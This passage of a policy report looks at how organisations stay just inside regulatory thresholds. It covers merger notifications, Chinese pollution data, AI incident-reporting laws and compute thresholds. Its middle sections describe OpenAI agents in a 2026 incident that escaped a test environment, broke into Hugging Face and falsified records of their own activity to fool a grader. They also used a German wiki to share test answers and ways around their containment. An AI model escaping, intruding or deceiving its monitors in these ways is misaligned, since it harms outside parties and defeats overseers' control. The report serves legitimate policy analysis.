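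Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold increased mergers but argues that nobody has shown that the additional mergers were harmful. Wollmann's study treats two companies as competitors if they share an industry code, and these codes are often much broader than a real market. Stapp cites research on 19 cartel cases in which the code had seemed to fit the market well. In 16, the industry was at least ten times the apparent size of the market the cartel affected. Blocked mergers are also too rare to reveal much, at 13 a year before the change and nine after. Wollmann concedes that the findings do not settle where the threshold should be, since exemptions save companies money and free up agency staff.

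The dialysis research partly answers the objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits. But dialysis is unusually local, and a small merger can leave patients with little choice, so the ratio of benefits to costs is probably much lower in other industries.

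The original study also had to leave out every deal whose price the companies had not published, about 60% of the total. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann studied these deals and found that mergers between competitors had risen among them too. Deals with unpublished prices also rose by nearly 50% relative to the rest after 2001, apparently because an announcement could alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise have missed. Researchers who use published figures to look for clustering below a threshold may therefore miss many of the most important cases.

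### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Chinese officials had a different incentive, because they took the readings that the central government used to judge them. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if a city's air pollution index stayed within 100. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitoring earned the full 20 points for air quality in its annual assessment if at least 85% of days qualified, and nothing if fewer than 30% did. Between those levels, each additional blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, even if the index was only just within 100.

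Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They tested whether the number of days at each concentration of PM10, the coarse particles behind about three quarters of the days that failed, dropped suddenly at the cut-off. They used concentrations rather than the index because the index is calculated through a set of straight-line conversions, which can themselves create a jump. Sixty-one cities, or 55%, had significantly more days just inside the cut-off than just outside it, when about six would be expected by chance. They also flagged 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified, and found almost no such drops at false cut-offs.

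The sharpness of the drop helps to distinguish false readings from real reductions in pollution. A city that closes factories for a few days does reduce pollution, and many of its readings may fall below the cut-off. But the weather varies, so officials cannot hold pollution at exactly 99, and the number of readings should still decline gradually. A sudden drop at the cut-off suggests that someone adjusted the figures after the air had been measured. This was fairly easy to do, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data, so officials could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

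Ghanem and Zhang also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. In nine pairs, the two cities reported different pollution levels under at least some conditions. This happened mostly on clear, still days, when residents would have had little reason to doubt a good reading. This test is weaker because neighbouring cities may have different air.

Neither test proves that officials falsified data, and the first would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Stronger evidence came when China automated its monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reported levels rose in more than 70% of cities, though the increase was statistically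 significant in only 33 cities. Changing who measures can therefore reveal much more than studying the old figures. For the same reason, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran a trial that made pollution auditors more independent.

The cheating near the cut-off was more modest. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false.

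### Four tactics

Organisations can stay inside a threshold by changing their conduct, splitting a project, changing the measurement or changing the label. These methods have little in common, as the hypothetical hospital shows. In its second quarter, 520 errors on 10,000 patients put it just over its 5% limit.

| Tactic | What the hospital does | Result | Are night patients safer? | How an outsider could notice |
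|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing conduct | A nurse rechecks some night arrivals and corrects 25 errors | 4.95% | Slightly | Rereading the records gives the same rate |
| Splitting | Managers make the night clinic a separate service, too small for the policy to cover | 3% for the day service | No | Adding up all services that use the model |
| Changing the measurement | Staff stop counting errors that they discover after a day, which removes 25 | 4.95% | No | Counting by the old method |
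| Changing the label | Staff record 25 errors as "reassessments" | 4.95% | No | Reassessments jump when the policy takes effect |

A threshold is meant to change conduct, so a cluster of organisations just inside it can be a sign of success. The nurse does prevent 25 errors. But the improvement stops as soon as the error rate falls below 5%, and in Chinese cities it could end when the factories reopened.

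An organisation can split a project so that no single part reaches the threshold, even though the whole is as risky as before. The evidence that companies do this in mergers is thin. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 change to more purchases by companies that had bought before, which would fit a strategy of acquiring a market piece by piece. But it also found a shift towards larger deals, which fits that strategy less well. In AI, a developer may be able to stay under a compute threshold by distillation, which trains one model on the output of another.

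Mergers offer much better evidence of changes in measurement. Deals just below the notification threshold more often included "earnouts", payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later. The buyer's board estimates what these are worth, which gives it some room to choose a lower figure. Buyers just below the threshold were also more likely to pay for insurance for the target's directors, or to accept more of the risk of problems after the sale, both of which could persuade a seller to take a lower price. Kepler and colleagues infer from these patterns that buyers were trying to avoid notification, but a buyer without that aim might also want an earnout if the business is risky.

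A poor measure can keep a review from opening even when no one manipulates the measure. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, point out that accounting rules leave most of a company's intangible capital, such as software and research it developed itself, out of its recorded assets. They find that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result.

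Relabelling a case moves it out of the category that a rule counts. Ghanem and Zhang cite research by Figlio and Getzler that linked high-stakes school testing to the reclassification of pupils as disabled, which can take their results out of a school's average. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, whatever their reasons, had the same effect when they called its liquidity shortfall "operational". Because relabelled cases leave the count altogether, a test that looks for cases bunched just inside the threshold will usually miss them.

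A remedy aimed at one tactic can push organisations towards another. In He's simulation, the regime with random audit margins and a backstop reduced the overall share of firms using strategies at the edge of the rule from 86.8% to 80.2%, but the share moving into loopholes rose from 11.4% to 12.6%.

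## Incident-reporting triggers and the Hugging Face breach

A company doesn't need to relabel an incident to avoid reporting it if the law's definition already leaves it out. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused the kind of event that many people assumed these laws would cover. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it to those states or to the European Union.

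### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changing or removing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
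- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

An event needs to fit only one category, but the first three require actual harm. Theft of weights or loss of control qualifies if it causes a single injury, while a catastrophic risk has to reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

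The definition of catastrophic risk also limits how the harm can come about. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its conduct must have been a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Read literally, that requirement would exclude a disaster nobody could have foreseen, even though the law is meant to alert officials to surprises.

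### How legislators narrowed the definition

Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025. The analysis does not name the categories, but stolen weights and loss of control are the two that now include a condition about death or injury. The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

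Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. They argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident, that a paperwork error could lead to a $1 million fine, and that companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation. A harm requirement partly meets these objections, because a company can usually confirm an injury much sooner than it can work out why a model misbehaved.

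But the requirement fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would learn little new from an incident with massive damage or loss of life. Under the final text, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone got hurt.

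### Applying the fourth category to the breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026 escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass the test.

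The breach exposed passwords and some private data, but there are no reports of injuries, so it does not fit the first three categories. The September amendments probably mattered here, because OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the breach fell outside the law if loss of control had been reportable without an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed the meaning of "loss of control", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define.

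The remaining category covers deception. The models probably qualify as frontier models, since OpenAI describes the internal research model that did most of the damage as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. SB 53 also covers unreleased models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena divide the rest of the definition into three elements, and the breach would have to satisfy all three.

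**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might also have used every available means without hiding anything, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell. Stronger evidence appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published for METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that the agents (copies of the models working through tasks on their own) had researched how to falsify the records of their own activity. About 7% of the records evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI could still dispute the purpose of the falsifications, because the agents were trying to fool an automated grader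 that they wrongly expected to read the records, and a grader may not count as "controls or monitoring".

The behaviour must occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The breach began during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably satisfies this element.

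Arnold and Llerena expect **materially increased catastrophic risk** to be the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most other improvements, and a breach with limited financial harm is far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. However, the law lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and evading a developer's control as ways a catastrophe could come about. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The law does not specify how large an increase in risk is material, so both readings are reasonable.

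Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. Reports are supposed to produce that knowledge, but under this trigger no report is due until the developer has it. SB 53's form even includes a question about why the incident qualifies.

OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. By then, METR's investigators had made only one of their three visits to OpenAI, and they published their evidence of falsified records 22 days after the deadline. OpenAI held those records all along and could have searched them sooner, but a rule that requires companies to report deception once they find it gives them a reason not to look hard.

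Some provisions make this easier. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later, which also addresses part of the business groups' complaint about the deadline. In Illinois, a "reasonable belief" is enough. But a developer in either state still needs some evidence for every element. Arnold and Llerena would make either deception or loss of control sufficient, but not necessary, for a report. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, a federal bill called FRONTIER takes a similar approach, defining a critical safety incident by four independent triggers, three of which require no harm.

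### Was the breach reportable in Europe?

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) sets out Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly results in any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
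- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough, and so is a violation of someone's rights without physical harm. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an incident also counts if the AI system caused it indirectly, such as when the system analyses a medical test wrongly and a doctor then makes a harmful decision. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems under a separate article, but Latham & Watkins suggest that providers of general-purpose models can use it as a reference.

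Article 55(1)(c) separately requires those providers, if their models carry systemic risk, to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face breach and ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it.

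It is unclear whether the harm was serious enough. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. But the agents downloaded four private code repositories, which might be serious harm to property, and any access to personal data could raise a question of fundamental rights. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in July that the answer would depend on consequences the companies were still investigating.

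A more basic dispute is whether the Act applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (August 2026) that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the test was internal, the model was unreleased, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation authorities solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

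One weakness in Küsters's argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach. OpenAI says the internal model drove the main break-in, but GPT-5.6 agents copied some private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the argument about unreleased models covers only part of the breach. OpenAI could reply that the version it was testing had some safeguards switched off and was not offered to customers.

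The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The agents operated in the real world, but "testing" suggests something a company does deliberately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies enough legal certainty.

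In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree with Küsters and consider the Hugging Face breach reportable. They warn, however, that later incidents may not be, so the EU may not be told about them. They also note that OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Reuters revealed another incident in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI's agents had spent two months using a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. They left about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, and shared answers to test questions and ways around the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it a case of misalignment,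 meaning that the agents had acted against the company's intentions.

On 7 September, the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the Act requires a report "without undue delay". OpenAI might have reported it promptly and in confidence, or only after journalists began asking questions.

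The duty to report the wiki incident is even less certain than the duty to report the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing from the wiki and that nobody has shown any measurable harm. The incident therefore fits neither of the code's deadlines well, and the exemption for unreleased models may also apply. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing laws would not cover such events.

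The two incidents show that the EU's broader list of harms helps little when a model behaves dangerously but hasn't yet hurt anyone. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, as do three of California's four categories.

### Who noticed first

A duty to report usually begins when a company discovers an incident, so the date of discovery can matter as much as the definition of an incident. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several earlier warnings inside the company.

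| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
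| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal service | They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led staff to evidence connecting the agents to the breach | They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

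METR's investigation cannot confirm this account. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's disclosure is public, so there is little doubt that Hugging Face identified the breach first. The dates of the internal warnings come only from OpenAI.

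OpenAI's public account of what it knew has also changed. In July, HSF Kramer understood that OpenAI had become aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. In early August, two OpenAI employees described the events at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Küsters's summary of their talk, the outage brought the agents' activity to light about two months after it began. The technical report then put the first sighting earlier, in late May. These accounts can all be true, since noticing strange behaviour is different from knowing about a break-in. But a company that wanted to delay a report could use the same distinction to argue that it had not yet "discovered" anything.

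The late May sighting came more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A trigger that covered forbidden internet access, whether or not it caused harm, could have opened a review in that time. The review might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

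The order of events is harder to establish for the German wiki. According to The Next Web, outside researchers found the agents' activity, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything publicly. It is unclear whether they learned of it from the researchers or discovered it themselves.

### What California has received

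California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, does not think the breach was reportable. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later defended the law by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

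That is a reasonable description of the law, but it does not explain why this incident should be left out. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. The state's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the breach and could read the definition differently.

No report of a critical safety incident to the office is public, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has received any. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If there have been no reports, companies may have had nothing reportable, read the definition narrowly, or broken the law, and a total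 of zero in the first annual summary would not show which.

The office may have learned about the breach through a different duty, which requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty applies even without an incident, but the summaries are also confidential. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to share risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

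### Did voluntary disclosure work?

The public arguably learned more about the Hugging Face breach from voluntary disclosure than it would have from a mandatory report. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after discovering it. It later published a technical report of more than 30 pages, spoke at Black Hat and gave outside investigators more than a thousand records of the agents' work. SB 53 would have required a report with the date, a short description, the reasons for reporting and a note on internal use, all kept from the public. Anthropic and Meta followed OpenAI's example and disclosed incidents in which their own agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

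But OpenAI spoke only after the victim had gone public. Hugging Face had staff who could detect an intrusion and a reason to warn its users. The dormant wiki had no such owner, and OpenAI did not acknowledge that incident until Reuters reported it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest voluntary disclosure works best when someone else is likely to reveal the incident anyway.

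A company that discloses voluntarily also decides which questions outsiders may ask. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they know of no important redactions beyond those they describe. They also say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about losing access, and could ask what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

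Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that voluntarily discloses information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Mandatory reporting would remove much of this disadvantage because competitors would have to disclose similar events. Küsters credits both companies for their openness but calls it "a weak foundation for a security regime".

In August, OpenAI also called for a stronger law, asking California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By November the state was proposing mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

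## Thresholds that decide which systems are covered

A company has to report incidents only if the law covers it. If OpenAI's models had fallen outside SB 53, nobody would have needed to argue about deception or loss of control. Some laws determine coverage by a measured quantity, such as training compute or revenue. Others cover systems that do a certain kind of work, and let each organisation decide whether its own system does it.

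### Compute and revenue

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

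The compute threshold is a proxy for the law's actual test, which is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that meets this test counts as having systemic risk, however little compute was used to train it. But a provider generally has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute threshold. Below that, unless the Commission designates the model, the provider would have to decide for itself that its model is among the most advanced, and it has little reason to do so.

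California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. It counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected data). The law's heavier duties depend on a $500 million revenue test, which combines the previous calendar year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates so that a company can't avoid those duties by splitting into smaller ones.

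Revenue is a lagging indicator for AI companies, which can spend investors' money on training long before they sell much. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2027, earns $300 million that year and earns $900 million in 2028. The heavier duties would begin in January 2029, almost two years after the training. Until then, the start-up would still have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty does not depend on revenue. The use of a four-quarter average similarly delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

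### A teacher that stays off the market

Distillation is the best-known way to train a capable model with little compute. A large "teacher" model produces outputs, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce them. The outputs may be ordinary text or "soft labels", which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it off the EU market. It then uses the teacher to train a student model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the student in Europe. The student's own training compute is a fifth of the EU threshold. If the teacher's compute is counted too, the total is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

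Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such a teacher an "incognito" model. They warned in February 2025 that the AI Act did not address this kind of reuse, and that the route's success would depend on whether authorities looked for models that companies use only internally. Five months later, the European Commission's guidelines settled the question in the developers' favour by letting providers leave the compute used to train the parent models in distillation out of their count.

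Providers do have to count the compute that a teacher uses to generate training data, unless the data are public. If the teacher generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best ten, all 100 count. This can add a lot to the total. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside a model) for each token (a word or part of a word), and running the model takes two. A teacher with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as in the example, and uses 10^12 FLOP for each token it later produces.

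The company could use the student's 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 111 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one with 33 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. If the teacher produces all the training data, generating it takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger student and 10^25 FLOP for the smaller one.

| What counts | Larger student, 3 trillion tokens | Smaller student, 10 trillion tokens |
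|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2 × 10^24 (below) | 2 × 10^24 (below) |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 5 × 10^24 (below) | 1.2 × 10^25 (above) |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.5 × 10^25 (above) | 4.2 × 10^25 (above) |

The Commission's approach corresponds to the middle row when the data stay private. It would cover the smaller student but not the larger one, although both had the same teacher and training budget. The company could also bring the smaller student below the threshold by using the teacher for only part of the data.

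### Which compute to count

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a more detailed proposal by outside experts, who do not speak for the centre. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) presume that all computation contributing directly to the final model's parameters counts. In doubtful cases, they ask whether the computation updates those parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. If it does neither, the provider can leave it out.

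Under this proposal, a fixed teacher's training would not count, but the compute it uses to produce soft labels would. Ordinary text written by the teacher would not count, because other developers could reuse it and an auditor would struggle to tell it from human writing. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble names synthetic data generation as something to include. Their treatment of soft labels is also hard to reconcile with their own test. When a fixed teacher labels an existing body of text, the labels don't depend on the first student's state, so the company can save them and train a second student on them.

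The proposal therefore lets a company keep a model under the threshold by changing how the teacher trains it. In the example, the smaller student stays at 2 × 10^24 FLOP (the top row of the table) if the teacher generates text for it, but crosses the threshold if the teacher supplies soft labels for the same number of tokens. Erben and colleagues expect such problems, warning that every definition creates an incentive to build models that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count.

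Providers also have some leeway in measurement, because they may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. If the smaller student's true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, an honest estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would be within the margin, and the provider would send no notice. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's design, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. With estimates of 0.86 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, the mean is about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, whereas a company free to choose would report the lower estimate and stay under it.

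The example might not work in court. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider does after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and they name distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that reading, the student might legally be the same model as its teacher and share its classification. But the guidelines exclude the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which supports the opposite conclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

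The teacher model might itself be covered. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the AI Act may apply to a model even if its developer never releases it. The same dispute over internal use followed the Hugging Face breach. If Andrš is right, the company would have to assess the teacher's risks, but the student model that customers use could still fall outside the heavier duties.

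### Two ways to close the gap

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the company released the teacher. This would cover the student in the example, but also those of many small developers. A team of six built Orca, a small language model, by training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. Under the proposed rule, such a team could take on a large company's duties because of how much compute someone else had used, and it might have no way to find out that amount. Limiting the rule to companies that own both models would avoid this, because they know how much compute each model took.

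They also suggest lowering the threshold for distilled models by the compute that distillation saves. They put the saving at up to tenfold, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP and cover the student. But the tenfold figure comes partly from students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student may also be less capable. In the language-model data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. That would put the threshold at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would again not be covered.

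Neither work reports a developer using distillation to avoid a rule. Companies have a good commercial reason to distill models, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. This makes gaming hard to prove, because a model distilled to avoid the threshold would look the same as one distilled to save money.

The example stays below California's threshold even if the count includes the teacher's training and all its outputs, which total at most 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the student's training. The same problem would arise in California with a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a student trained with 2 × 10^25. SB 53 counts compute used for "material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model, but a student is arguably a new model rather than a modified one.

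### Objections to compute as a proxy

Even if compute could be counted perfectly, it might not be the right thing to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised three objections to it in a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google has a stake in the matter because compute thresholds cover some of its models, but others can check the evidence behind the objections.

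Some training improves a model much more than other training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI gave additional training in reasoning and more time to think. The score rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so the estimate is a guess, and part of the gain came from the longer thinking time. But if the estimate is roughly right, a model could become far more capable while going from 9.0 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU threshold.

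DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. It is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not carry over to the largest models, but the student in the example used a larger share, almost 7%. Developers also use compute that most counts leave out. Besides distillation, Epoch AI points to reward models, which score another model's answers during training and so strongly affect what it learns. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models.

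The third objection is that a model can become more capable after training. A model with access to a coding environment or web search can do much more than the same model without them. It also does better when it uses more compute on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. They doubt that many companies would do this just to avoid regulation, because every answer would cost much more. But companies now do it to get better answers, so the threshold can miss very capable systems even when no one is trying to game it.

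### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. They argue that a threshold only needs to find the few models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. Epoch AI agrees that compute may be good enough for this, partly because the companies that spend the most will probably keep producing the most capable models. But it warns that thresholds will work less well even for this if the compute that regulators count explains less of what makes models capable.

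The main attraction of a compute threshold is that nearly everyone falls below it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. At that price, the teacher in the example costs $30 million and the student $2 million. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than a million models, including over 80,000 versions of Meta's Llama, while only about 20 models anywhere appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that had to test every model's abilities before deciding whether the law covered it would have to test many hobbyists' projects.

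The number of models above 10^25 has since grown. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

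Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but widen the distillation gap. At 10^26 FLOP, both the teacher and the student in the example would escape the heavier duties, even on a full cumulative count. Defenders reply that a model of that size is no longer at the frontier. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, but distillation lets a developer pass abilities from a much larger teacher to a student far below the threshold.

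Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could detect distilled models by comparing models' test results with their reported compute and investigating any that perform unusually well for their compute. This would also flag models whose developers had found a better training method. The comparison is possible only because compute is a number that regulators can check against other evidence.

### When the employer decides

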